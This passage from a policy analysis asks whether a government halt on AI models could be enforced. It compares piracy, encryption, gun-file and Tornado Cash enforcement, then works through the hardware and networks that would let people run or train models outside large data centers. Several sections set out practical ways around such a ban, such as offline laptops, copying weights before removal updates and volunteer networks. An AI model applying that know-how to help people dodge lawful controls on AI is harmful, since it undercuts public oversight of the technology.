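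The controls failed to contain a free program, but they weakened the software that large companies sold for two decades. American firms shipped deliberately weakened encryption in the export versions of their software. Many web servers still supported it long after the government simplified the rules in January 2000, a change that the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack that forced browsers to fall back on this old encryption. According to Censys' *The FREAK Attack*, more than a third of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were exposed.

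### DeCSS and the AACS key

Film studios encrypted DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, released DeCSS, a small program that removed the encryption. American studios won a court order against several websites in January 2000, and a later ruling also barred the hacker magazine *2600* from linking to copies elsewhere. Opponents printed the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as a poem. In 2004 a California appeals court threw out an injunction in a parallel case because so many people had published the code that it was no longer a secret.

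Commercial products were easier to stop. The American company 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software, lost in court in February 2004 and closed that August. Free video players continued to use similar code to unlock DVDs.

In 2007 the organization behind AACS, the copy protection on high-definition discs, tried to suppress a 32-character key by sending takedown demands to several websites. When the news site Digg removed posts containing the key on May 1, users flooded the site with new ones, and Digg gave in the same day. A Google search found the key on about 9,400 pages that afternoon and nearly 300,000 the next morning.

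The AACS organization could at least change the keys on future discs so that the published key would not open them. The published key still opened discs already in the shops, and another key leaked within weeks.

### Napster, BitTorrent and The Pirate Bay

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from each other's computers. The songs were on users' drives, but Napster's own servers held the list of who had what. Record companies sued, a court ordered Napster to block copyrighted songs in March 2001, and the service shut down that July. One order to one company was enough to stop the service, as it was with Claude Fable 5. But the users still had their songs, and many moved to networks such as Kazaa, which had no central list.

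BitTorrent let people copy files without relying on any company, but they still needed a way to find those files. The Swedish site The Pirate Bay offered a searchable index. The site was back online within days after police seized its servers in 2006, and it stayed up after a court convicted its operators in 2009. Courts in several countries then ordered internet providers to block it, which made the files harder to reach but did not remove them.

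Britain blocked piracy sites in three waves, which allowed researchers to measure the effect. Six internet providers with 98% of the market had to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used browsing records from a company that pays people to let it track their computers. The records for the 2014 wave covered 24,620 users.

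Because the blocks applied to nearly everyone, the researchers had no unaffected control group. Instead, they compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them. If the frequent visitors' use of Netflix and similar services rose more than other people's after a block, the researchers attributed the difference to the block.

| Sites blocked | Visits to the blocked sites | Visits to paid streaming sites | Visits to other piracy sites |
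|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay (2012) | Down 80% to 95% | No lasting increase | Up at other torrent sites |
| 19 sites (2013) | Down 80% to 90% | Up 8% | Down at file-hosting sites, no sign of a fall at torrent sites |
| 53 sites (2014) | Down 88% | Up 7% to 12% | Down, by an uncertain amount |

Danaher and colleagues think that blocking many sites worked because it made piracy more trouble. Somebody who lost only The Pirate Bay probably knew another site already, but somebody who lost dozens had to find a new one, learn how it worked and risk downloading malware. The 2013 results support this explanation. Several of the blocked sites collected links to file-hosting sites, and visits fell at the file hosts but not at torrent sites. If people had simply become more afraid of the law, visits should have fallen at both.

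The increases in legal use are small in absolute terms, between 0.16 and 0.25 extra streaming visits a month for each affected person in 2014. They cover only the three months after each wave, so users may have gone back to piracy later. The research group receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which gave it an interest in a positive result, although the researchers state that they worked without outside oversight. An earlier paper on the 2014 wave, which Smith describes in *Website Blocking Revisited*, estimated that total piracy among affected users fell by 22%. The 2020 paper does not estimate this, because visits to unblocked piracy sites had already been falling before November.

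The 122 heaviest users in the 2014 panel cut their visits to piracy sites of all kinds from about 264 a month to about 78, which was still far more than anyone else made.

Earlier studies reviewed by Danaher and colleagues suggest that enforcement works better when it removes the files and not only the links. The closure of Megaupload, which stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, raised digital film revenue by 6.5% to 8.5%. When the authorities closed Kino.to, a German site that mainly linked to files stored elsewhere, new linking sites replaced it and legal viewing did not increase.

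Action against individual users has worked too, though it is expensive and unpopular. People who shared music shared fewer files after the American record industry publicly threatened them, but most of the music remained available. A Swedish law that made it easier to sue pirates raised music sales by 36% for six months, but sales returned to normal as enforcement weakened.

### 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed posted plans for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Within days, the State Department told the group to take the plans down while it decided whether posting them broke arms export rules. The group complied, but by then people had downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times, and copies soon turned up on The Pirate Bay.

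Defense Distributed sued, and in 2018 the government agreed to let it publish the files. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the agreement that summer at the request of several states, so the group sold the files to American customers by mail instead. Nobody counts the guns that people print at home, so it is hard to tell how much the orders reduced their number. Other designers have since published plans for much better weapons, including the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine released in 2020 that rebels in Myanmar have used in combat.

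The gun case also changed the export rules. Published material is normally exempt, but when the Commerce Department took over most of these controls in 2020, it made an exception for files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or milling machine to make a gun. Those files stay under export control even if they are on a public website. The department could presumably write a similar exception for model weights, which would give it a legal case against Americans who post them but would not remove any copies.

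### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a program that hides where money came from on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network that keeps a public record of every payment. Users pay fixed amounts, such as one ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address. The record doesn't show which deposit belongs to which withdrawal. The program runs on the network's many computers, and nobody can change or delete it.

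On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury put the crypto mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. According to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), the Treasury alleged that the mixer had laundered the proceeds of cybercrime, including more than $455 million stolen by the North Korean hacking group Lazarus. Police in Amsterdam arrested one of the mixer's developers within days.

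The program kept running, but most of its users left. Estimates of the decline vary with the measure and the period. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed study, found that transaction volume fell by about 72%. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) put the fall in daily transactions at 97%. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found a drop of more than 90% within a month on each of three networks, two of them with weaker ties to the United States than Ethereum. In *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, the blockchain data company Bitquery counted 22,498 deposits on Ethereum in the second quarter of 2022 and 3,004 in the fourth.

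Much of this happened because companies and individuals around the program stopped helping. Popular wallet apps disabled access or showed warnings. Ethermine, which had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than anyone else, stopped handling them, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). Many users also relied on relayers, people who submit withdrawals for a fee. Seven of the ten largest relayers quit for good, according to Bitquery.

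The few companies that continued to process Tornado Cash transactions were enough to keep the tool usable. Brownworth and colleagues studied the companies that assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks, the units in which the network records them. They found that after a court ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, two of these companies produced more than half of the blocks that included Tornado Cash transactions.

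Most of the people who stopped using Tornado Cash after the sanctions were not the Treasury's targets. Wu and Bear found that the share of depositors whose money came from ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges, which check their customers' identities, fell from about 14% before the sanctions to under 3% afterward. They also cite a study that found attackers used Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum security incidents through mid-2025. Many lawful users seem to have switched to Railgun, a rival that screens deposits against lists of suspicious addresses. Its share of such transactions rose from 13% in 2022 to 71% in 2025.

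The sanctions ended on March 21, 2025, after a federal appeals court held that unchangeable programs of this kind are not property that the Treasury can block, as Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* explains. Cristodaro and colleagues saw no real recovery in the next three months. Bitquery did see a recovery, with 69% more deposits in April 2025 than in March, and Tornado Cash had its busiest month ever in July 2026. These findings can be reconciled because activity in early 2025 was so low that a large percentage increase hardly shows on a chart covering several years, and because most of the growth came after June 2025, when Cristodaro and colleagues' data end.

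The recovery was also uneven, with about a third fewer depositors than before the sanctions. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026) reports that somebody who had robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Drift put $44 million of that day's total of about $57 million through Tornado Cash in under two hours on July 23, 2026.

### How model weights differ from these files

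Weights are much larger than most of these files. Nobody could print Kimi K3 on a T-shirt or paste it into a comment, as Digg's users did with the AACS key. At 3,000 characters a page, its 1.56 terabytes would fill about 520 million pages, compared with 6,000 for PGP. But people who share films are used to moving large files. Kimi K3 is the size of about 800 two-gigabyte films, and the smallest version of Qwen3.8-27B is the size of six.

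Hardware is a more serious obstacle. Any laptop can play a pirated film, and a cheap 3D printer can make a gun, but the largest models need expensive servers that few people own. Governments can therefore target the machines as well as the files. Targeting machines was never a realistic way to stop music piracy.

AI models also lose value faster than songs, because people abandon most models within a year or two for better ones. If a government banned a single model, most users would probably switch to a newer legal one, much as British pirates moved to Netflix and Tornado Cash users moved to Railgun.

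A halt would leave no legal AI service to move to, so people who wanted AI would have more reason to look for an illegal copy than the British pirates did. If the halt also stopped the development of new models, the surviving copies would no longer become outdated. Fast obsolescence therefore helps a ban on one model much more than it helps a halt.

Tornado Cash had another weakness that AI models lack. It hides each user among the others, so everyone who left made it less useful to those who stayed. Cristodaro and colleagues think this drove more people away. A model works just as well if only one person is running it, though that person would miss out on other people's improvements and bug fixes.

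The British results suggest that a government should target many sources of a model at once. Removing it only from Hugging Face might resemble the 2012 block of The Pirate Bay, with users moving to ModelScope or a torrent. If all the well-known sites and cloud companies removed it at the same time, casual users might give up. Hugging Face also stores the files itself, as Megaupload did, so removing the model there would break links from other websites too.

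The benefit of reducing use depends on how the harm is spread among users. A film studio's losses grow roughly with the number of pirates, so it benefits each time one stops. The danger from an AI model may come from a few users, whom a ban is least likely to deter. One of them could fine-tune a surviving copy for cyberattacks and run it on as many machines as they could buy, rent or break into. If a ban cut a model's users by 90% but the rest included most of the criminals, the number of attacks might hardly change.

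## What it takes to run a model outside a large data center

Anyone who keeps a copy of a banned model also needs a computer that can run it. The main limits are how much memory the computer has and how fast its processor can read that memory. Two formulas give a good first estimate:

- Memory needed = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8 + working memory
- Maximum speed for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

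Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes, and each is about three quarters of an English word. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can read from its memory each second.

The speed formula works because a model writes one token at a time. The computer has to read all the weights the model uses for each token, so it reads them 500 times to write a 500-token answer. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, show that a chip with more computing power but the same memory bandwidth would be no faster for a single user. Quantization makes a model faster as well as smaller. Going from 16 bits per weight to four raises the maximum speed fourfold, about as much as the last two generations of Nvidia's data-center chips did.

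Working memory is mostly the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far. At 16-bit precision, its size in bytes is 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2. The first 2 is for storing both a key and a value, and the last is for the two bytes each number takes. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, which makes about 262 kilobytes per token, or 2.6 GB for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. The computer also has to read the cache for every new token, so long conversations are slower.

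### From a phone to a pair of servers

A model with 32 billion weights at four bits each needs 16 GB of memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB and reads 1.8 terabytes per second. Because it must read all the weights for each token, it can generate at most about 112 tokens per second. That is more than 80 words a second, far faster than anyone reads. With Qwen3-32B, the other 16 GB would hold a conversation of about 60,000 tokens. At that length, the card would have to read 32 GB for each token, and the limit would fall to 56 tokens per second.

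Real files are slightly larger than the formula predicts because they usually keep some weights at higher precision. Qwen3.6 27B should take 13.5 GB at four bits but takes 15 GB, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026). The same article estimates that models of this kind typically lose one to three points at four bits on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark on which Qwen3.6 27B scores 46 at full precision. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card trailed the most advanced models by 6 to 12 months.

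Real speeds are also lower than the formula's maximum, sometimes much lower. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user. Nvidia's L4 chip achieved about 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the much faster H100 achieved only 27%, probably because fixed delays take up more of the time when each read is faster. A gaming card running a 32-billion-weight model has more to read per token, so it should lose a smaller share of its speed to them, but 112 tokens per second is still the maximum.

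| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | Model at 4 bits | Weights | Maximum speed for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone | 8 to 16 GB | 77 GB/s | 8 billion weights | 4 GB | 19 tokens/s |
| MacBook Pro (M5 Max) | Up to 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 70 billion weights | 35 GB | 18 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 32 billion weights | 16 GB | 112 tokens/s |
| One H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 70 billion weights | 35 GB | 96 tokens/s |

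Patel and Singh find that the phone's speed of 19 tokens per second matches what people get on current phones. Most models that run on phones have at most about 4 billion weights, because the operating system and other apps need memory too.

The largest open-weight models are far too large for any of these machines. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs 13 of them for its weights alone. Data centers usually install H100s in servers of eight, so the model needs two servers, each costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. Their 16 chips have 1,280 GB in total, which leaves 280 GB for conversations. The August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to this size, with files totaling 893 GB according to Willison's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026).

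Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, needs 20 H100 chips, which takes three servers. Its stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, should need about the same, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with further training. Newer chips have more memory, so a single server can hold the whole model. Dell's page for K3 lists a server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible, and eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory.

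### Mixture-of-experts models

Kimi K3 and most other very large open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design. Many of their layers contain small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In Kimi K3, each of these layers has 896 experts and the router picks 16, so the model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token.

The computer still has to store all the weights, because the next token may need different experts. But for each token it reads only 104 billion of them, which take up 52 GB at four bits each, about a thirtieth of the full model. In the formulas, the memory requirement therefore depends on the total number of weights, while the speed depends on the number read per token.

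Models that use only some of their weights for each token suit computers with a lot of fairly slow memory, such as expensive Apple laptops. An M4 Max laptop produces only 8 to 12 tokens per second with an ordinary 70-billion-weight model stored at four bits per weight. It produces 40 to 60 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is larger but uses only 5.1 billion weights per token, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. Speeds on these laptops fall by 30% to 50% once a conversation passes about 10,000 tokens. A gaming card benefits less from such models because gpt-oss-120b, at 63 GB, doesn't fit in its memory.

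Some programmers have got around the memory limit by leaving the experts on the computer's internal drive and loading only those that the router picks. Willison (2026) reports in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* that in March 2026 Dan Woods ran a Qwen model with 397 billion weights on a 48 GB MacBook at more than 5.5 tokens per second. Willison called the technique promising. Within a week, somebody had the same model running on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second.

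The most extreme case is WASTE, a program its developers presented on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for Kimi K3. It runs all of K3 on a 64 GB MacBook after compressing most of the weights to about three bits each, which loses some accuracy. Each token requires about 17 GB of expert data, mostly read from the drive, so the laptop produces one token every three seconds. A 500-word answer would take more than half an hour. K3 also reasons in writing before it answers, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than eight hours.

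A laptop owner can run one of the strongest open-weight models, but too slowly for urgent tasks. That might still be good enough for someone who wants a single answer that no lawful service would give.

### Models that come with a phone or PC

Many people already have a small model on their device without having downloaded one. Apple's model has about 3 billion weights and runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and later iPhones. It summarizes and rewrites text, and since iOS 26 other companies' apps can use it. Apple sends harder requests to a larger model on its own servers, so a halt that closed those servers would disable only part of the service.

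Google's equivalent, Gemini Nano, runs on recent high-end Android phones and in the Chrome browser on sufficiently powerful desktop computers. Microsoft's Phi Silica has 3.3 billion weights and runs on Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers with a dedicated AI processor.

Apple alone probably accounts for several hundred million devices that can run an AI model, including some whose owners have the AI features switched off. The company sells more than 200 million iPhones a year, and every new iPhone released since September 2024 can run these features.

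The makers could disable most of these models through updates. In January 2025, Apple used a software update to suspend AI summaries of news notifications after the BBC complained that they had garbled its headlines. Microsoft distributes new versions of Phi Silica through Windows Update. Chrome downloads and replaces Gemini Nano automatically and deletes it if the computer runs low on disk space, so Google already has a way to remove it.

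A government could therefore halt most on-device AI by sending orders to three American companies, much as it stopped Fable 5 with an order to one. This would be slower, because an update may take weeks to reach most phones and won't reach phones that stay offline. Owners can also copy the weights before an update removes them. In 2024, people extracted an early version of Gemini Nano from Chrome and uploaded it to Hugging Face.

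Governments would also have the least reason to worry about these small models. Unless the aim was to stop all AI, a halt could exempt them at little risk, which would spare hundreds of millions of people an unpopular update.

### llama.cpp and Ollama

No company has the same control over freely downloaded software. The program llama.cpp, for example, does not update itself. Its maintainers could stop publishing new versions or add a block to the next one, but neither would affect copies already installed.

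Ollama, which is easier to use, is more like a phone maker's system because its Mac and Windows apps download updates automatically, though the user still has to restart the app to install them. Ollama's code is public, so if the company added a block, other programmers could release a version without it.

Public code also lets users check whether a program contacts its developer. One Hugging Face user had Qwen3.6-27B, a model that fits on a gaming graphics card, review the code of WASTE. The review found no network calls in the part that runs the model, and nothing that reports back to the developers. An AI review can miss things, but a user can also prevent any contact by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

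Apple and Microsoft already block programs they classify as malicious on the operating systems they make, and a government could order them to block llama.cpp and Ollama too. That would probably stop many casual users. Others could turn off the protection, compile the program themselves or install Linux, which has no single maker who could enforce such a block.

### Why sharing a chip makes AI cheaper

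A chip that serves one person spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights running on Nvidia's A100 chip, ignoring that the model is too large for one A100. The chip has to read all 140 GB of weights for each token, and it reads 2 terabytes per second, so it can produce 14 tokens per second. The arithmetic for those tokens uses 0.6% of the chip's computing power.

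A data center uses the idle capacity by handling many conversations together, which is called batching. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token in every conversation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a total of 2,621 tokens per second for 128 conversations on four chips with 8-bit weights, or about 20 for each user. The same four chips could produce at most 114 tokens per second for one person, according to the speed formula, so batching raises their output to about 23 times that rate.

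Conversations processed together can share each reading of the model's weights, but each needs its own cache, which limits the saving. *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) models each step as one reading of the weights plus one reading of each conversation's cache. As conversations get longer, the caches account for more of the reading, so sharing the weights saves proportionally less. AI agents often have long histories, so they benefit less than short chats do.

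Mixture-of-experts models need even more simultaneous users before sharing a chip cluster becomes efficient. If 128 people used Kimi K3 at once and the router picked experts at random, the cluster would have to read about 90% of the experts in each layer at every step, and each of those experts would serve only two or three people. A provider with thousands of simultaneous users can serve many more people each time it reads an expert. This may be one reason Moonshot AI reportedly recommends at least 64 chips for serving K3 commercially, although 20 H100s can hold the weights.

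Running a model at home can cost more than buying similar output from a data center. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would use about 24 cents of electricity per million tokens if it ran the 32-billion-weight model at its maximum speed. Spreading the card's $2,500 price over three years of continuous use would add another 24 cents. In April 2026, DeepSeek charged 28 cents per million output tokens for V4 Flash (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). That model scores about the same as Qwen3.6 27B, so the home user would pay roughly 70% more for similar quality. Someone who used the card for only an hour a day would pay nearly $6 per million tokens, mostly for the card.

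### Running many agents at home

People can use batching at home as well, if they have enough work to keep the card busy. An RTX 5090 running Qwen3-32B has room for about five agents, each with a history of 10,000 tokens. Together they could produce up to about 310 tokens per second, roughly three times the rate of one agent alone. Memory runs out long before computing power does, and a single agent with a history of 50,000 tokens would take up as much memory as all five.

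For a small model, data-center chips cost more to buy than gaming cards for the same output. An H100 could run about 23 of the same agents and produce a little over three times as many tokens as the gaming card, but it costs around ten times as much. Data centers have an advantage mainly because they have enough customers to keep their chips busy and can run models that don't fit on a gaming card. If a halt closed them, someone who wanted to run a few agents around the clock would pay little more.

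Running a thousand such agents would take about 200 gaming cards, which would cost $500,000, not counting the computers to hold them. Few people could do that at home, although a company or a criminal group could. The total number of agents across society would depend on how many suitable cards people own and how many of those cards they would use to run agents.

Home users could get very little output from the strongest models. A thousand laptops running Kimi K3 from their internal drives would together produce about 330 tokens per second, roughly what one gaming graphics card can produce with the much smaller Qwen model.

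## Small cloud providers, GPU rental marketplaces and peer-to-peer networks

People who cannot afford the hardware for a large model can rent it, or pool their computers with other people's. A halt would probably begin with the hyperscalers, the five largest US owners of computing capacity (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). That would leave specialist clouds that rent out their own GPUs, marketplaces where other owners rent out their machines, and peer-to-peer networks in which strangers' computers run one model together.

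| Supplier | Who could receive a halt order | What that party can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist cloud | The company | Customer accounts, power use and network traffic, plus the model if the company runs it | All its machines |
| Marketplace | The company behind the site, or each machine owner | Accounts, payments and who rents which machine | Rentals through the site, but not the machines |
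| Peer-to-peer network | The coordinator, if there is one, or each participant | Which computers take part and which piece of the model each holds | Sometimes the whole network, sometimes only a website |

### Specialist clouds

CoreWeave, the best-known specialist cloud, had more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centers at the end of 2024 and has grown a lot since. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's AI chips at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Most of CoreWeave's competitors are much smaller. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so a shutdown order to Microsoft would have idled many of CoreWeave's machines too.

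A provider that rents out whole servers knows who is paying and how much electricity the machines draw, but it doesn't normally look at what the machines are running. It might struggle to tell a banned model from a permitted one. It can still cut off a customer, or an entire building, without knowing which models are running.

Other companies run open-weight models themselves and sell access to them. In April 2026, Together AI's *Scheduled Network Maintenance* (2026) warned customers that ten models from five Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, might be slow or unavailable during a 51-hour window. A company like this knows which models it runs and can stop one and leave the rest on, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

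Even firms that promote decentralized AI may run an ordinary cloud business. Prime Intellect, which organizes training over the internet, also rents out clusters of up to 256 H100s and handles the billing, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect Hybrid Cloud and Protocol*. A cluster of 256 H100s could hold 12 copies of Kimi K3.

### Marketplaces for other people's machines

Anyone from a hobbyist with one gaming card to a data center can rent out machines on Vast.ai, which has advertised more than 10,000 GPUs. Salad uses gamers' PCs while their owners aren't playing, and has advertised about 60,000 active GPUs a day. If all of those were RTX 4090s, high-end gaming cards with about a sixth of an H100's computing power, they would amount to 10,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's world total. Akash, which records its rental agreements on a blockchain, had only several hundred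 GPUs in 2025. These are mostly the marketplaces' own figures, and adding them up could count some machines twice, since an owner can list the same machine in several places.

Vast.ai and Salad are each run by a single company that could stop all rentals on its platform in a day, though the machines' owners could still use them or rent them out privately. Akash has no company that assigns the jobs, so a government would have to approach the machine owners one by one or pressure the businesses that make the network convenient to use. Pressure on such businesses drove most users away from Tornado Cash.

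Some newer marketplaces sell answers instead of machine time. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a design for one and a small live example called BeeNet. The main difficulty is that a machine owner can save money by secretly running a smaller model than the customer ordered. Checking an answer costs about as much as producing it, so Lin and Zhang would rerun only a few randomly chosen jobs. They would also hold back each owner's pay for about a week, and an owner caught cheating would lose all the pay being held. In their mathematical model, one check per machine every three days is enough to make cheating unprofitable, however busy the machine is.

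Someone has to assign a network's jobs, hold its money and judge its disputes. On BeeNet, one operator does all of this and could be ordered to stop. Lin and Zhang want to transfer these powers in stages until the network can survive losing any operator, but BeeNet is only at the first stage. They sent it 32 test requests, and every reply carried the same cluster label, so the test provides no evidence that independent owners' machines were involved.

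The economics also favor a central operator. At BeeNet's prices, an owner would earn 5.6 cents per million tokens. Lin and Zhang estimate that the electricity costs 7.8 cents if the card serves one user at a time, but only 1.9 cents if it produces 400 tokens per second for many users at once. Owners therefore lose money unless somebody sends them a steady stream of customers.

### How Petals splits a model among volunteers

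Petals, a project of the BigScience research workshop, lets volunteers run a model that is too large for any one of their computers. Large models process each token through dozens of layers in a fixed order, and every volunteer's machine holds a few consecutive layers. Before a conversation starts, the user's computer finds a chain of machines that together hold all of them, as *Petals* (2022) explains. It then repeats three steps:

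1. The user's computer converts the latest token into a list of numbers and sends it to the first machine in the chain.
2. Each machine runs its layers and passes the result to the next.
3. The user's computer turns the final result into a new token.

The list of numbers takes up only a few kilobytes, so low bandwidth has little effect on speed, but the delay at each handover adds up. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 70B on three machines. Cutting the bandwidth by 90% left the speed unchanged at 2.29 tokens per second. Adding a round-trip delay of a tenth of a second reduced it to 1.57.

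Volunteers can switch off their computers at any moment, and when a machine disconnects, its working memory of the conversation is lost. The user's computer therefore keeps a copy of everything that each part of the chain has received. If a machine fails, the user's computer finds another with the same layers and sends it the copy. Machines also move to whichever layers are short of volunteers. When Borzunov and colleagues simulated failures in 1% of transfers with a small model, Petals still produced 3.38 tokens per second, compared with 0.18 for a system that started over after each failure.

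A government that removed some of the volunteers would therefore slow the network without stopping it. To stop it, the government would have to remove all the machines holding a particular layer before others could take over.

The measured speeds were modest. BLOOM, the largest model in the tests, has 176 billion weights.

| Setup for BLOOM (2023) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Three A100 chips in one server, no internet | 2.46 |
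| 14 machines across Europe and North America, using Petals | 0.83 |
| One GPU loading the model piece by piece from the computer's main memory, best possible case | 0.18 |

At 0.83 tokens per second, a 500-word answer takes about 13 minutes. The website of BigScience's Petals project later advertised up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B. The newest model on the site, Llama 3.1, dates from July 2024.

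Researchers have since built successors to Petals. *Parallax* (2025) plans routes for the whole network at once, which Petals does not. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) describes another system, BloomBee, and reports that a common way of speeding up models in data centers slows them down over the internet. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, but sending the drafts between computers takes more time than the method saves.

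None of this work demonstrates a volunteer network running the strongest open-weight models at a useful speed. Kimi K3's weights would fill at least 49 RTX 5090 gaming cards. If passing data from one card to the next took a twentieth of a second, each token would take about 2.5 seconds, only slightly faster than the three seconds a single MacBook needs when reading K3 from its internal drive. The network could serve many people at once, with each card working on a different conversation, but each person would still wait about 2.5 seconds per token.

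### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two activities that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company spreads a training run over several of its own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes such a run across a dozen sites, which a government could still stop with one order. In decentralized training, many contributors pool their computers, ideally with nobody in charge.

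Most decentralized runs give every participant a complete copy of the model, so everyone needs enough hardware for the whole model. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant trained alone for 20 minutes, then shared a heavily compressed summary of the changes, which took about 70 seconds. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together rent for about $50 an hour, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*. On average, only 17 participants contributed at a time.

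Orion-100B instead split the model across individual A100 chips, much as Petals does. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to train Pluralis-8B mostly on consumer GPUs. Volunteers joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run. The run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place.

The table compares these runs with two earlier ones, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience. It also includes Marin, an open project that trains on computing donated by a foundation, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The last column uses a standard approximation of six operations per weight per token and counts only the weights a model uses for each token.

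| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Hardware | Operations (× 10²²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 29 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 groups of 8 or more B200s | 48 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in five US data centers | 0.07 |
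| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 |
| Marin (planned total) | 535 billion, 23 billion per token | 18 trillion | Donated computing | 248 |

The number of weights in a model is a poor guide to how much training it received. Orion-100B was the largest decentralized model, but it was trained on about a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B because its developers only wanted to test their system and stopped after two days. Marin's single donation should pay for about five times as much training as Covenant-72B received.

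Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized training runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which came out three months later, used about as much computing as those decentralized runs. It scores about as well on general-knowledge tests as Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. Epoch AI thinks much larger runs are technically possible, but doubts that decentralized developers will gather enough hardware for a frontier-scale run this decade.

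Fine-tuning a finished model over the internet is easier. Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to fine-tune an existing model with 32 billion weights, and most of the work was generating practice answers, which needs little communication. The resulting model, INTELLECT-2, seems to have performed worse than the original, though Kryś and colleagues are unsure whether the decentralized method was to blame.

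### Whether anybody is left to order

Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network might run or train models with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". The main reason for doubt, which they also give, is that releasing a model's weights does not by itself spread its abilities widely, because running the model for many people takes specialized chips that mostly sit in large clusters, which a government can find. In October 2026, Vance-Law and Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center reported that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remained concentrated, although working alternatives existed for everything else.

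So far, every large training run has had people in charge or hardware that a government could locate. Covenant-72B relied on a validator, a program that chose which contributions to accept, and on storage from the US company Cloudflare. Pluralis ran the service that admitted volunteers to its run, and its own machines did all the averaging. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized", though they hope a later version will not need a coordinator.

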